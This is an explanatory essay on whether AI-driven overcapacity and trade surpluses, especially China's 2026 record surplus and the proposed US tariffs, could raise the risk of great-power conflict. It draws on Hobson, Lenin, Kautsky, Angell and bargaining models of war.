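# Could AI-driven overcapacity and export competition destabilize great-power relations?

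## Overcapacity, trade surpluses and the question of war

An old argument in political economy, best known from the early twentieth-century work of John Hobson and Vladimir Lenin, holds that countries which produce more than their own people buy end up fighting over foreign customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the argument topical again, because AI may lower production costs faster than household incomes grow, and because the chips and servers that run it have themselves become a large export. In the first eleven months of 2026, China exported $1.16 trillion more than it imported, and its semiconductor exports rose 112% on a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *China's Record Trade Surplus Deepens Global Tensions* (2026). In November, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that practices in 14 economies "relating to structural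 excess capacity" burden American commerce, and it proposed new tariffs on those economies. The question is whether such trade disputes can raise the risk of armed conflict between great powers, above all the United States and China.

### What the terms mean

Overcapacity is the lasting ability to produce more of a good than buyers will take at prices that cover its cost. It has to last because any firm that builds a plant ahead of a growing market has spare capacity for a while. In *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China*, written for the European Parliament, Mayr, Musitz and colleagues (2026) require that capacity grow faster than economically viable demand for five to seven years. They also require that weak producers stay open and that the excess go into warehouses, price cuts or exports. Ten of the 14 Chinese industrial sectors they examined met the test. Stocks of goods were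 unusually high in eleven sectors, while only six sold an elevated share abroad, so exports are one outlet among several and in China probably not the main one. Mayr and colleagues compared growth in firms' long-term assets with growth in their sales inside China, so a sector that builds plants for existing foreign customers will also wrongly appear to have overcapacity.

Underconsumption is a lasting shortfall of household spending relative to what an economy can produce. Writers who use the idea usually blame the distribution of income. Owners of capital save more of each extra dollar than workers do, so spending lags when the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, declines. Households can also save more as a precaution when the social safety net is weak, and the International Monetary Fund's *Rising Global Imbalances Underscore Need to Confront Domestic Distortions*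 (2026) traces part of China's surplus to such saving.

Beijing rejects the charge of overcapacity. The Ministry of Commerce's *China's Position on the So-called Excess Capacity Issue* (2026) attributes an average of 93% of the country's growth between 2013 and 2024 to domestic demand. But a twelve-year average can hide a recent change. Steven Barnett, an economist at the University of Hong Kong quoted by China Money Network, says Chinese growth has relied more on foreign demand in the past three years than at any time since the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

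A trade surplus is the amount by which a country's exports exceed its imports. A country can have a surplus while its factories run at full capacity, or idle factories and no surplus. Yet USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), the March notice that opened the inquiry under a US law against unfair foreign trade practices, treats large or persistent surpluses and unused capacity as evidence of the same problem. Its own figures show similar capacity use in a surplus country and a deficit country. Chinese industry used 74.4% of its capacity in 2025, a year of record surplus, while American industry used 75.2% in November 2024, when the United States had a large deficit.

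The list of accused countries has the same problem. Norway's goods surplus was 13.8% of its national output in 2024, but its main exports were oil and gas, so the surplus is not evidence of too many factories. Japan is on the list despite a global goods deficit of roughly $36 billion, a figure that the economist Menzie Chinn cites in Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?* (2026). Chinn also found that the 80% utilization rate USTR treats as healthy comes from the literature on steel. In comments prepared for the investigation, Lincicome (2026) objected that the notice contains no single authoritative definition of what is under investigation.

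The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington institute that regards Chinese overcapacity as a deliberate weapon, and China's Ministry of Commerce agree about little else, but both distinguish surpluses from excess capacity. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations* (2026) insists that a manufacturing surplus is no sign of excess capacity and that low utilization need not be one either. The ministry calls surpluses and excess capacity "not synonymous". Utilization rates also depend on how capacity is defined. Mayr and colleagues cite work in which rates were about ten percentage points higher when economists defined capacity by cost rather than by what the machines could physically produce.

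### Where a surplus comes from

A country's output in a year has three possible uses. Households and the government consume part of it, part goes into investment, and foreigners buy the rest, net of what the country imports. With Y for output, C for household and government consumption, I for investment and NX for net exports:

Y = C + I + NX

National saving, S, is the output that nobody at home consumes, so S = Y − C. Substituting gives

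NX = S − I

Take an economy with an output of 100. Households and the government spend 60, which leaves saving of 40. Investment uses 25 of that, and the remaining 15 is net exports. Capacity appears nowhere in the equation, so the same surplus can go with full factories or with idle ones:

| Imaginary economy | Most it could produce | Output | Household and government spending | Saving | Investment | Net exports |
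|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, full factories | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Surplus, idle factories | 125 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Deficit, idle factories | 125 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

Strictly speaking, a country's saving minus its investment equals its current account balance rather than its trade balance. The current account is the trade balance plus net income from abroad and net transfers, as the Center for Macroeconomics and Development's *Global Imbalances and Geopolitical Fragmentation* sets out. The difference matters for China, whose deficits in services and investment income make its current account surplus smaller than its surplus in goods.

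A trade surplus can grow without a single new factory, which the word "overcapacity" tends to hide. In the example, if investment falls from 25 to 20 while output and consumption hold steady, the surplus rises to 20. Something like this has happened in China. In the IMF's yearly review of external balances, Allen, Caruso Bloeck and colleagues (2026) put Chinese private saving at around 39% of national output between 2015 and 2019, roughly double the level in other economies. Saving that high explains why China has a surplus at all. They attribute the surplus's growth since 2023 mainly to falling investment, first in real estate and then, from the second half of 2025, in manufacturing and infrastructure too.

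The identity also does not guarantee a foreign buyer. Suppose consumption in the example drops from 60 to 50 and foreigners buy no more than before, leaving ten units unsold. National accountants count these additions to inventories as investment, and the surplus stays at 15. If unsold goods keep piling up, firms cut production and the economy shrinks. Underconsumption can therefore lead to unsold inventories or a recession at home rather than higher exports.

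An accounting identity also does not show what causes an imbalance. Michael Pettis, a longtime observer of the Chinese economy, objects to how the IMF interprets it, according to Open Magazine's *IMF Recognises Global Imbalances*. Pettis argues that if each country's balance depended only on its own saving and investment, the world would balance "by coincidence", since every surplus needs a deficit somewhere else. Some countries must therefore be adjusting to what others do. Allen and colleagues allow for such spillovers but give more weight to domestic conditions. The disagreement matters politically because it affects which country is blamed. On Pettis's reading, China may be partly responsible for an American deficit, while Allen and colleagues attribute it mainly to low public saving in the United States.

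Subsidies may affect a country's overall balance less than their prominence in public debate suggests. The IMF staff paper *Understanding Global Imbalances* (2026) finds that support for particular firms or sectors has small and ambiguous effects on the current account. Economy-wide policies that hold down consumption, such as accumulating foreign reserves while restricting capital flows, can have a much larger effect. Some IMF directors cautioned that this result may depend on the model and on limited data. If the result holds, a glut of electric cars can ruin foreign carmakers without changing the exporting country's surplus much, because its other exports shrink or its imports grow.

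### Two meanings of "AI-driven"

AI could contribute to overcapacity by making other goods cheaper, which is the route closest to the old argument. Robots and software that let a factory make more cars or machine tools with fewer workers raise what a country can produce, and if wages lag behind output, they may hold down what its households can buy.

In the other version, the exports are the AI products themselves: chips, servers, and access to models. These exports account for most of the AI effect visible in the 2026 trade figures. CNA's *China's trade surplus hits record US$1.16 trillion as exports stay strong* (2026) reports that exports fuelled by the AI boom have shielded China from weak consumer demand and a long investment slump. Allen and colleagues report that the United States has bought much more from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as US technology companies invest.

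So far, these sales have had little to do with overcapacity. China's memory-chip makers have gained from a worldwide shortage, and a country that sells scarce goods at high prices belongs in the first row of the table. The shortage may not last. Xu (2025), in *How is innovation competition exacerbating global overcapacity?*, warned that governments which see semiconductors and AI as a condition of national security will subsidize them beyond what the market can absorb. But a dispute over who may buy scarce chips differs from one over a flood of cheap cars, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

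### From unsold goods to armed crisis

For overcapacity to end in war, a good many things have to happen, each of which makes the next more likely:

1. Capacity outgrows home demand.
2. The excess goes abroad.
3. Rivals lose industry and close their markets.
4. Governments come to treat markets and inputs as security matters.
5. Armed crisis becomes more likely.

Much of the current debate concerns the middle of this chain, where trade becomes a security matter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Shock 2.0* (2025), written for the US Congress, describes Chinese goods flooding world markets, competitors deindustrializing, and Beijing gaining control of supply chokepoints that it can use for coercion. *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge*, a commentary on the website of China's Fujian provincial Department of Commerce, warns that once officials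 routinely describe factories and exports in the language of security, almost any competitive advantage can justify tariffs or exclusion. Both texts come from interested parties, and although they agree that trade is becoming a security matter, they disagree about who is responsible.

How a government responds to a glut depends partly on whether it thinks the glut is intended as an attack. ITIF argues that China's surplus production is "exactly what China wants", a means of capturing markets and making other countries dependent. The evidence that Mayr and colleagues gathered from the Chinese policy debate fits this claim poorly. Chinese officials complain of "involution", meaning ruinous price competition, and blame local governments for investing too much. They want to curb this competition because it hinders technological upgrading. Both accounts could be partly right, since Beijing may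 want the market share but dislike the losses that come with it.

It is also unclear whether overcapacity or rivalry comes first. In Xu's account, governments build chip and clean-energy plants ahead of demand because they already distrust one another, then protect their weaker firms from the resulting slump, which prolongs the overcapacity. If that is right, overcapacity is as much an effect of bad relations between great powers as a cause of them, and China would still be a rival in AI even if it consumed more and exported less. Xu forecasts deflation and fragmented trade, but not armed conflict.

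This chain has five links, and it fails if any one of them does. Evenett (2026), in *Beijing and Washington, DC Clash Over Excess Capacity*, set out ten questions that anyone who wants import restrictions on these grounds ought to answer, from what excess capacity means to whether a tariff has ever reduced it, and noted that the case can fail at several of them. His questions cover only trade policy, and a claim about war requires further steps. If each link had an 80% probability of holding once the earlier ones did, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, and even if the chain failed, great powers could still fight for reasons unrelated to exports.

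"Destabilize" is a loose word for the far end of this process. It helps to think of a ladder with four rungs:

- **Tariffs** are taxes on imports. Governments impose them on friends as well as on rivals.
- **Embargoes** forbid the sale or purchase of particular goods. Limits on selling advanced AI chips to named countries belong here.
- **Militarized disputes** are threats, displays or uses of military force between states, whether or not they become wars.
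- **War** is sustained fighting between the armed forces of states.

Evidence of a trade conflict is not evidence that countries are heading toward war. The tariffs the United States proposed in November 2026 show how wide the gap between the two can be. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Chinese goods would face an additional 20%, on top of roughly 25% left over from Donald Trump's first term, and that the new rate could double if talks break down. The increase is steep, but it stays within the cap that Washington and Beijing had agreed in their trade truce, and it needs a public hearing first. A senior American official who presented it also expressed a wish for "stability with the Chinese". The same list includes Japan and South Korea, which the United States has treaties to defend. Trump and Xi Jinping were meanwhile preparing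 for what would be their fourth meeting of the year.

Three schools of thought disagree about whether states escalate from there. Proponents of the surplus thesis, from Hobson and Lenin onward, argue that unsold goods or idle savings push states into conflict over foreign outlets. Defenders of the commercial peace argue that trade and investment between states make war between them less likely, because both sides would lose by it. Proponents of the third view argue that the volume of trade has little effect by itself, and that the outcome depends on a government's trade expectations, meaning its beliefs about whether it will be able to buy and sell abroad in future, together with its fear of losing power relative to a rival.

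## The view that surplus production drives states into conflict

The surplus thesis began with John Hobson, a liberal English journalist. According to Long, in *J.A. Hobson's Approach to International Relations*, the *Manchester Guardian* sent Hobson to South Africa in 1899, and he came home convinced that mine owners had manipulated British politics. In *Imperialism*, Hobson (1902) offered a general explanation of why rich countries seize poor ones.

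### Hobson and the savings that find no use

Hobson wanted to explain why Britain kept spending heavily to annex tropical territories that turned out to be poor markets. Britain's trade with its colonies had stopped growing, and its best customers were rival industrial countries that it had no wish to conquer. He argued that a small group profited from expansion while everyone else paid for it.

His main example was the United States, which had recently taken over Hawaii and the Philippines. American manufacturers had grown under the protection of high tariffs, competed on price, and then merged into trusts large enough to control an industry. The mergers made a few people so rich that they could not spend all their income, and they saved the rest almost automatically.

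Hobson had no objection to saving as such. Savings do good when they pay for machines whose products people go on to buy. The trouble begins when owners save so much that new machines would make more than households can afford. The invented figures below show how this can happen, assuming for simplicity that workers spend everything they earn:

| | Before | After machines improve | After redistribution |
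|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Workers' income, all of it spent | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Owners' spending | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Owners' saving | 25 | 47 | 27 |
| Profitable investment at home | 25 | 27 | 27 |
| Saving with no outlet at home | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, better machines raise output by 30, but wages rise by only 5. Owners save 47 and can use only 27 of that profitably at home, so they have to send the other 20 abroad if the country is to avoid a slump.

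Economists of the time replied that whatever a country produces is also someone's income, so too little demand in one industry must mean unmet demand in another. Hobson agreed that production creates enough income to buy everything produced, but concluded that a general glut is possible only because some people decline to spend. As evidence that gluts were general, he pointed to the money that sat idle in banks during depressions, which he argued would have been drawn out if any other industry had been short of capital. But people also hold on to cash because a depression frightens them, so the idle money may have been a result of the slump.

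Trusts made the problem worse. A trust raises its profits by closing its worst mills and running only the best, so it has more money to invest but less use for it in its own industry. An oil or sugar magnate could buy into another industry until a trust formed there as well. After that, Hobson saw two outlets abroad. Manufacturers could run their mills at full capacity and sell the excess in other countries below the home price, or owners could invest their savings there. By his figures, American exports of manufactures rose from £31 million in 1890 to £88 million in 1900. But farm exports were still twice as large, at £181 million, and exports of manufactures could also have risen because a young industry was becoming more competitive.

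Hobson's last step was to explain why businesses seeking foreign markets would involve the government. He conceded that nobody needs to own a country to trade with it. But European countries had tariffs and manufacturers of their own, so he expected American business to turn to China, the Pacific and South America. It would want those markets to itself, and competition from Germany and Britain would lead it to ask Washington for help. He thought the magnates would get that help because they controlled the Republican Party. They would also profit from empire itself, since a government that acquires colonies needs loans, ships and guns.

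Some American supporters of expansion had already made the same diagnosis. Charles Conant, a financial journalist, argued in *The Economic Basis of Imperialism* (1898) that advanced countries were saving more than they could profitably invest at home, and that the United States should therefore compete for outlets abroad. A supporter and an opponent of empire thus both believed there was a domestic glut. Their agreement does not prove that there was one, but governments act on such beliefs even when they are mistaken.

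Conant wanted colonies, but Hobson wanted higher wages and higher taxes on unearned income. In the last column of the table, 20 moves from owners, who would have saved it, to workers, who spend it, and no surplus is left. The result is the same if the government taxes the 20 and spends it on public services. These were needed, since more than a quarter of the people in British towns lived in severe poverty. Once the money went to them, Hobson wrote, "there will be no need to fight for foreign markets". He added that the remedy fails if workers save their raises or if the new taxes merely replace other taxes on the rich. Long rejects the common charge that Hobson was an economic determinist, and the remedy supports Long, since it assumes that a country can choose higher wages over colonies. Thomas Hauner, Branko Milanovic and Suresh Naidu have since tested the theory on data from before 1914.

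### Luxemburg, Hilferding and Lenin

Marxists adopted the idea of a surplus but thought it was harder to remedy. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, argued that a purely capitalist economy could never sell everything it made. Workers buy goods worth what they earn, and capitalists buy what they consume and replace what wears out. Neither group can buy the remaining goods, whose sale would yield the profit that capitalists mean to reinvest. She concluded that the buyers have to come from outside capitalism, as when English mills sold cotton cloth to peasants in Europe, India and Africa.

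Each such sale helps draw the non-capitalist buyers into capitalism, so fewer of them remain. Luxemburg therefore defined imperialism as a competition for what was left of the non-capitalist world. She also argued that armies had a direct economic role, forcing trade on societies that had no place for it, and traced this back to the conquest of the Americas. On her account, higher wages would not absorb the surplus, because she had already counted workers' spending.

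Her argument has a gap, however, because firms also sell to other firms that are expanding. A steel company that reinvests its profit may buy machines from an engineering company, which reinvests in turn and buys steel. This can continue as long as both expect to sell what their new plants will make. Her theory also fits the present poorly, because China sells most of its exports to thoroughly capitalist countries.

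In *Finance Capital* (1910), Rudolf Hilferding traced the drive for territory to cartels, groups of firms that fix prices among themselves. A tariff lets a cartel charge customers at home more than the world price and use the extra profit to undersell its rivals abroad. A bigger protected market yields more profit to subsidize exports, so every cartel has a reason to want its country's customs border to enclose more territory. Other countries have to raise their own tariffs to keep up. Banks support this expansion because they own or finance the cartels and have money to invest. The resulting policy aims to control as much territory as possible, put a tariff wall around it, and reserve it for the nation's own monopolies.

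This reasoning led Hilferding to a fairly accurate forecast in 1910. Germany had fast-growing industry and few colonies, and he thought its conflict with Britain was moving toward "a solution by force". But he also saw forces that worked against war. French savers had lent money to businesses under German management in South America and so had an interest in German success, and governments feared that a war would strengthen socialists at home. He wrote that whether the forces for or against war prevailed would vary from case to case.

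Lenin's *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written during the First World War, left much less room for chance. He took the idea of surplus capital from Hobson and the role of the banks from Hilferding. By his definition, capitalism becomes imperialism when it has five features: monopolies dominate industry; the big banks merge with them; the export of capital, as distinct from goods, becomes especially important; international cartels share out markets; and the great powers have finished dividing the world's territory.

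The completed division of the world matters most for war because once no land is unclaimed, a power can expand only by taking from another. Lenin added that the powers grow at different speeds, so a division that matched their strength when they made it soon stops matching. He cited pig iron production, which rose from 4.9 million to 17.6 million tons in Germany between 1892 and 1912, but only from 6.8 million to 9 million in Britain. Yet between 1890 and 1913, the railways of Britain and its colonies grew by about 100,000 kilometers, compared with 25,000 for Germany and its colonies. Lenin saw no way other than war to correct such a mismatch under capitalism.

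Lenin rejected the idea of preventing this by raising living standards. He argued that doing so would reduce capitalists' profits, and that they would always rather invest in poor countries, where labor and land were cheap. "If capitalism did these things it would not be capitalism", he wrote. That claim was too strong, since workers in the industrial countries became far richer during the twentieth century and those countries are still capitalist. The theory does not settle whether a given government will redistribute enough, and soon enough, because that depends on politics.

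### Kautsky's peaceful cartel

Lenin was arguing mainly with Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the generation before the war. In *Ultra-imperialism*, Kautsky (1914) agreed that industrial countries needed farming regions as suppliers and customers, but denied that they had to fight each other over them. He argued that free trade had met this need while Britain was far ahead in industry, that colonial rivalry had replaced free trade after other countries caught up, and that something else might replace colonial rivalry. Just as companies that ruin each other by competing often form a cartel, the strongest powers might give up their arms race and exploit the rest of the world together. He considered this a different evil that socialists would have to fight just as hard.

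Kautsky expected this because he thought rivalry cost capitalists too much. German government bonds that paid 3 marks a year sold for 89 marks in 1905 and 77 in the middle of 1914, so an investor's return rose from about 3.4% to 3.9%, and new borrowing became more expensive. Kautsky blamed the arms race and the cost of colonies. But fast-growing industry also competes for savings, so armaments may not explain the whole rise. The rise also fits poorly with Lenin's argument, because a glut of savings should make borrowing cheaper, unless investment abroad was already absorbing the excess.

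Kautsky finished most of the essay shortly before the war, and it came out six weeks after the fighting began. In the published version, he called a peaceful cartel "not impossible" from a purely economic standpoint, and he warned that the war might instead speed up the arms race and end in a short armistice. This is more careful than New Left Review's description of him as confidently predicting that such a war was impossible just as it broke out. In a passage from April 1915 that Lenin quoted, Kautsky admitted that national hatred might crush the weak beginnings of cooperation.

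Lenin answered that partners in a cartel divide the spoils by strength, and that their relative strength changes because they grow unevenly. Fifty years earlier, Germany had been insignificant compared with Britain, and Japan compared with Russia. He accepted that the powers could cooperate for a time, as they had when they put down the Boxer Rebellion in China together in 1900, but he called any such alliance a "truce" between wars. Hilferding had used the same word for agreements among international cartels, which break down whenever tariffs or market positions change.

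Later history has at times supported both Lenin and Kautsky. The sociologist Ho-fung Hung argues in *Rereading Lenin’s Imperialism at the Time of US–China Rivalry* (Spectre, 2021) that the two world wars vindicated Lenin. *Kautsky Was Wrong. Then He Was Right* (Jacobin, 2026) counters that the order after 1945 closely resembled what Kautsky had described. West Germany and Japan narrowed the economic gap with the United States without trying to redivide the world by force, which is hard to explain if uneven growth leads to war. But both relied on the American military for protection, and all three countries feared the Soviet Union. The United States and China have no such ties, so the peace among capitalist allies is weak evidence of how they will act.

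### Surplus goods and surplus savings

Hobson treated surplus goods and surplus savings almost as a single problem, and in a country's accounts net exports match the saving left over after investment. But exporters and investors want different things from a foreign government.

A seller wants customers with money and low tariffs in their country. Once a customer has paid, the seller can sell next year's goods elsewhere. Rich countries make the best customers, but conquering one would be self-defeating because, as Hilferding pointed out, the conqueror would bring a rival's factories inside its own market. A surplus of goods should therefore lead to price-cutting, tariffs, and disputes over market access.

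An investor who builds a railway or a mine abroad waits decades to recover the money and cannot move the asset if things go wrong. Hilferding argued that investors therefore call for trustworthy courts and a compliant local government far more than traders do, and that they most prefer outright rule by their own state. By this argument, surplus savings lead states to intervene in poor and weakly governed countries and to quarrel with rival powers whose investors want the same concessions.

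Loans link the two, and Hilferding showed how with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that a poor country can export goods worth £1 million a year. If it pays for its imports as it goes, it can buy £1 million worth. If it borrows at 10% and uses its exports to pay the interest, it can buy £10 million worth at once, because a tenth of £10 million is £1 million. With X for yearly export earnings and r for the interest rate, the largest loan it can service is

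L = X / r

At 5% the figure doubles to £20 million. But all the country's export earnings now go to its creditors, so it can buy nothing more until someone lends to it again. Figures that Lenin took from the economist Alfred Lansburgh show a similar pattern. German exports to Argentina reached 60.7 million marks in 1889, during a burst of lending, and fell to 18.6 million two years later.

Lenders also attached conditions. Hilferding wrote that Serbia could get a loan from Austria, Germany or France only if it bought its guns or rolling stock from Skoda, Krupp or Schneider. Interest rates hardly differed between lenders, so they competed through diplomatic pressure. An order for artillery became a decision about which great power to side with. This is the most convincing part of the old theory because it describes how an ordinary sale can become a security matter without conquest.

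The evidence that savings were invested where the powers were seizing land is weaker. According to Lenin's own figures for around 1910, Britain, France and Germany had 140 billion marks invested abroad, 96 billion of it in Europe and the Americas. Some of the money in the Americas was in Canada, part of the British Empire. But France had invested most of its money in Europe, above all in its ally Russia, and Germany had invested 35 billion marks abroad though it had hardly any colonies.

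### Hung, and Klein and Pettis

The best-known recent versions concern China and the United States. *Clash of Empires* (Hung 2022) attributes the worsening of their relations to changes in corporate behavior rather than ideology, since the two countries grew closer in the 1990s and 2000s despite deep ideological differences. In Hung's account, the Chinese economy slowed after 2010, and state-backed Chinese companies expanded at the expense of American ones, both in China and elsewhere. American companies that had lobbied hard for China in Washington then stopped doing so. Meanwhile, China's exports of industrial overcapacity provoked geopolitical competition with the United States.

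Hobson's theory is that business pushes the government toward expansion, whereas Hung argues that American business had been restraining Washington and that rivalry grew when it stopped. Hung's account is more plausible than a conspiracy of business leaders, since it only requires companies to stop spending money on a cause that no longer profits them. But China's economy and armed forces kept growing through the same years, so Washington might have become wary regardless of what American companies wanted.

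The essay in Spectre applies the savings version of the argument. It compares the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of loans and construction projects abroad, to German banks' loans for foreign railways, which required the borrowers to buy German equipment. Hung dates the surge in Chinese capital exports to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and expects the rivalry to intensify. Unlike Lenin, however, he denies that war is inevitable. He argues that the two governments can compete for influence inside bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and that higher household incomes in both countries would reduce the need for outlets abroad.

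Matthew Klein and Michael Pettis are closer to Hobson. *Trade Wars Are Class Wars* (2020) argues that conflicts between trading countries come from inequality within them. When workers and retirees in China or Germany receive too little of their country's income to buy all it produces, the excess goes abroad. The United States takes in much of it because its financial markets are large and open to foreign savings, and it loses factory jobs or takes on more debt as a result. Workers lose in both the surplus countries and the United States, and politicians on each side blame the other. Klein and Pettis connect the imbalance to conflict in their subtitle, warning that rising inequality "threatens international peace".

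Unlike Lenin, Klein and Pettis believe that governments can redistribute income without abolishing capitalism. They also differ from him over where the surplus goes. In Lenin's account, surplus capital went to poor countries in search of high profits, and it needed protection there. Much of the surplus that Klein and Pettis describe has gone into American bonds and other assets in rich countries, and Chinese holders of US Treasury bonds do not need military force to protect their investment. The conflict in their account is over jobs, debt and blame, which makes tariffs much easier to explain than war.

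A reviewer of both books found their comparison with earlier imperial rivalries useful but objected that the books explain too much by economics and neglect how rivalry changes politics within the states involved. The reviewer saw rivalry helping the radical right and new forms of authoritarian rule. This objection weakens the case for redistribution as a cure, because a nationalist government that came to power during a trade conflict might continue it after the surplus had gone.

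Some Leninists now explain conflict between states without appealing to surplus production. In *Breaking the Stranglehold*, a pro-China polemic, Sinha (2026) argues that American power rests on a monopoly over advanced technology, including AI, and that Washington restricts chip exports to protect that monopoly. This differs from the surplus theory because a country with more chips than it could sell would look for customers, and the United States has been turning some away.

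### The argument with AI as the source of the surplus

With AI in the place of Hobson's machines and trusts, the surplus thesis needs seven premises:

| Premise | What AI does to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Productive capacity grows quickly. | Strengthens it |
| 2. Most of the new income goes to owners, who save much of it. | Strengthens it if the labor share falls |
| 3. Investment at home cannot absorb the savings. | Weakens it during the building boom, and may strengthen it later |
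| 4. The government does not move enough income to people who would spend it. | Leaves the choice open, but may weaken workers' bargaining power |
| 5. The surplus goes abroad, where there are too few outlets for every power. | Strengthens it if several powers automate at once |
| 6. Owners get their government to secure outlets against rivals. | Leaves it untouched |
| 7. The powers cannot agree on how to share the outlets, and one of them uses force. | May upset agreements sooner, but leaves the choice of force untouched |

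AI best fits the first step of the argument, in which production outgrows demand at home. Hobson thought that every improvement in production methods increased the pressure to expand abroad, because wages failed to keep up with efficiency. Software and robots that replace workers could widen that gap more than the machinery he knew, although models of automation differ on whether demand would keep up.

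For now, the AI boom absorbs the kind of savings that Hobson thought would lie idle, because data centers, power plants and chip factories are expensive to build. The pressure he described would appear only if companies stopped building them while profits continued.

AI may also make Hobson's remedy harder to carry out. He relied on both trade unions and taxes. Unions get their strength from employers' need for workers, which falls as machines take over the work. The remedy would then depend more on taxes, and so on politicians, whom the owners of AI companies would have strong reason to lobby.

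The premise about agreements comes mostly from Lenin. In about twenty years, Germany went from producing less pig iron than Britain to producing almost twice as much. If AI lets one country pull ahead faster than that, a bargain over markets or technology could become outdated soon after the two sides sign it. But this danger does not depend on a surplus, since a country that imports more than it exports can also gain strength from AI.

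Whether surplus production leads to the use of force depends largely on what the owners of AI have abroad. A company that sells access to a model from servers at home is like the cotton exporter: it needs customers, but if it loses one it can look for another. A company that builds data centers in a foreign country has invested in something it cannot move, much as the railway investors did, so it has more reason to want its own government's protection. That protection can be a treaty, an insurance scheme or a security guarantee to the host country. It would lead to a clash between great powers only if a rival threatened the investment and the home government decided it was worth fighting for.

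## The view that commerce restrains war

Norman Angell (1909) argued in *The Great Illusion* that a modern country could conquer a rich neighbor and gain nothing by it. Many Europeans before the First World War assumed instead that a nation's prosperity depended on its military power. On this view, a growing Germany would need British colonies and markets, and only the Royal Navy could keep Germany from taking them.

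### Angell and Schumpeter

When a state annexes a province, it also annexes the people who own the property there. Angell pointed out that no ordinary German became richer when Germany took Alsace from France in 1871. Conquest does not remove competitors either. If Germany annexed Holland, Dutch merchants would sell inside the German customs border and compete harder than before. Hilferding also noticed this difficulty. A conqueror could confiscate property, but Angell thought this would backfire because businesses in different countries depended on one another's credit. German trade relied on English credit, so a German army that looted the Bank of England would damage German firms too.

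Angell also used bond prices to argue that wealth can be safe without armies. Belgian 3% government bonds sold at 96 and German ones at 82, so investors accepted a yearly return of about 3.1% from Belgium but wanted about 3.7% from Germany. Norway, which had almost no army, could borrow at about 3.4%, while Russia, with four million soldiers, paid about 4.3%. But these differences may show only that armies are expensive, since a government that borrows heavily for weapons has to offer lenders more. Belgium was also less safe than its bondholders thought, because Germany invaded it in 1914.

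Angell argued that war was futile, not that it was impossible. He thought governments would keep preparing for it as long as they believed conquest was profitable, so he wanted to change public opinion. The First World War therefore does not refute his claim that conquest is unprofitable. But it suggests that making this case does little to prevent war when governments disbelieve it or are fighting for something other than economic gain.

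In 1918 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter tried to explain why capitalist countries kept attempting conquest if it was unprofitable, in a work since excerpted as *Capitalism Will (Eventually) Displace Imperialism* (2015). He called imperialism a leftover from the age of warrior kings and nobles. He argued that people in a capitalist economy put their energy into earning a living and get used to weighing costs, so they come to see wars of conquest as a distraction. As evidence he cited the peace parties that arose wherever capitalism spread, the care with which governments of his day described every war as defensive, and the fact that the United States had left Canada and Mexico independent. The last example is weak, because the United States had taken about half of Mexico's territory in 1848 and took over Hawaii and the Philippines half a century later.

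Schumpeter argued that no class gains from expansion under free trade. A country benefits from trade because it has more goods to buy, and it can buy them without owning the place they come from. He did concede much of Hilferding's case about cartels. When cartels in several countries dump goods on one another's markets, each ruins the others' plans, and "the idea of military force readily suggests itself". But only the cartels and their bankers gain, and everyone else loses. In a passage that the Internet Modern History Sourcebook reproduces, Schumpeter argued that these groups could bring about wars only because Europe had inherited armies and a military nobility from an earlier age.

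The Mises Institute's *Explaining Imperialism*, a sympathetic review, objects that Schumpeter defined imperialism so narrowly that his theory explains very little actual expansion. His account of dumping is more useful today, though it fits China only in part. The cartels he described kept prices high at home and low abroad, whereas Chinese manufacturers also undercut each other at home, a practice Beijing complains about.

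### What trade adds to a bargain

Later political scientists asked why two states that both lose by fighting do not agree on the likely result instead. *Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) gives an example in which states A and B dispute something worth $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Each would accept any settlement that gives it at least $30, so A's share can be anything from $30 to $70.

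Suppose that trade between them is also worth $10 a side and that a war would end it. This forgone gain is the opportunity cost of war. Each state would now settle for as little as $20, so A's share can be anything from $20 to $80. In general, let W be the value of the prize, p the chance that A wins, c each side's cost of fighting and b its gain from trade. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

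pW − c_A − b_A ≤ x ≤ pW + c_B + b_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B + b_A + b_B, which here rises from 40 to 60.

Trading states already had plenty of acceptable settlements, so a wider range does not by itself explain why they would fight less. In this theory, they fight because neither knows how much the other will put up with. Suppose that only B knows its own cost of war, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. A makes a single offer, and B accepts it or fights. A low offer leaves more for A, but B will fight if its cost of war is low.

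Gartzke and colleagues concluded that trade makes no difference here. A knows that B has $10 of trade to lose, so A offers $10 less, and B fights in exactly the same cases as before. Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in this reasoning: A has trade to lose as well, and that makes A more generous. If R is the most that war could cost B, their solution gives

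chance of war = (R − c_A − b_A − b_B) / 2R

or zero where the formula would give a negative number. In the example, R is 40 and c_A is 20, which gives these results:

| A's gain from trade | B's gain from trade | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $40 | 25% |
| $5 | $5 | $40 | 12.5% |
| $0 | $10 | $35 | 12.5% |
| $10 | $10 | $40 | 0% |

When both sides gain equally from trade, A's fear of losing that trade offsets its wish to exploit B's reluctance to fight. A still offers $40, and B has more reason to accept. When only B gains from trade, the risk of war still falls, but A exploits B's dependence by offering $5 less.

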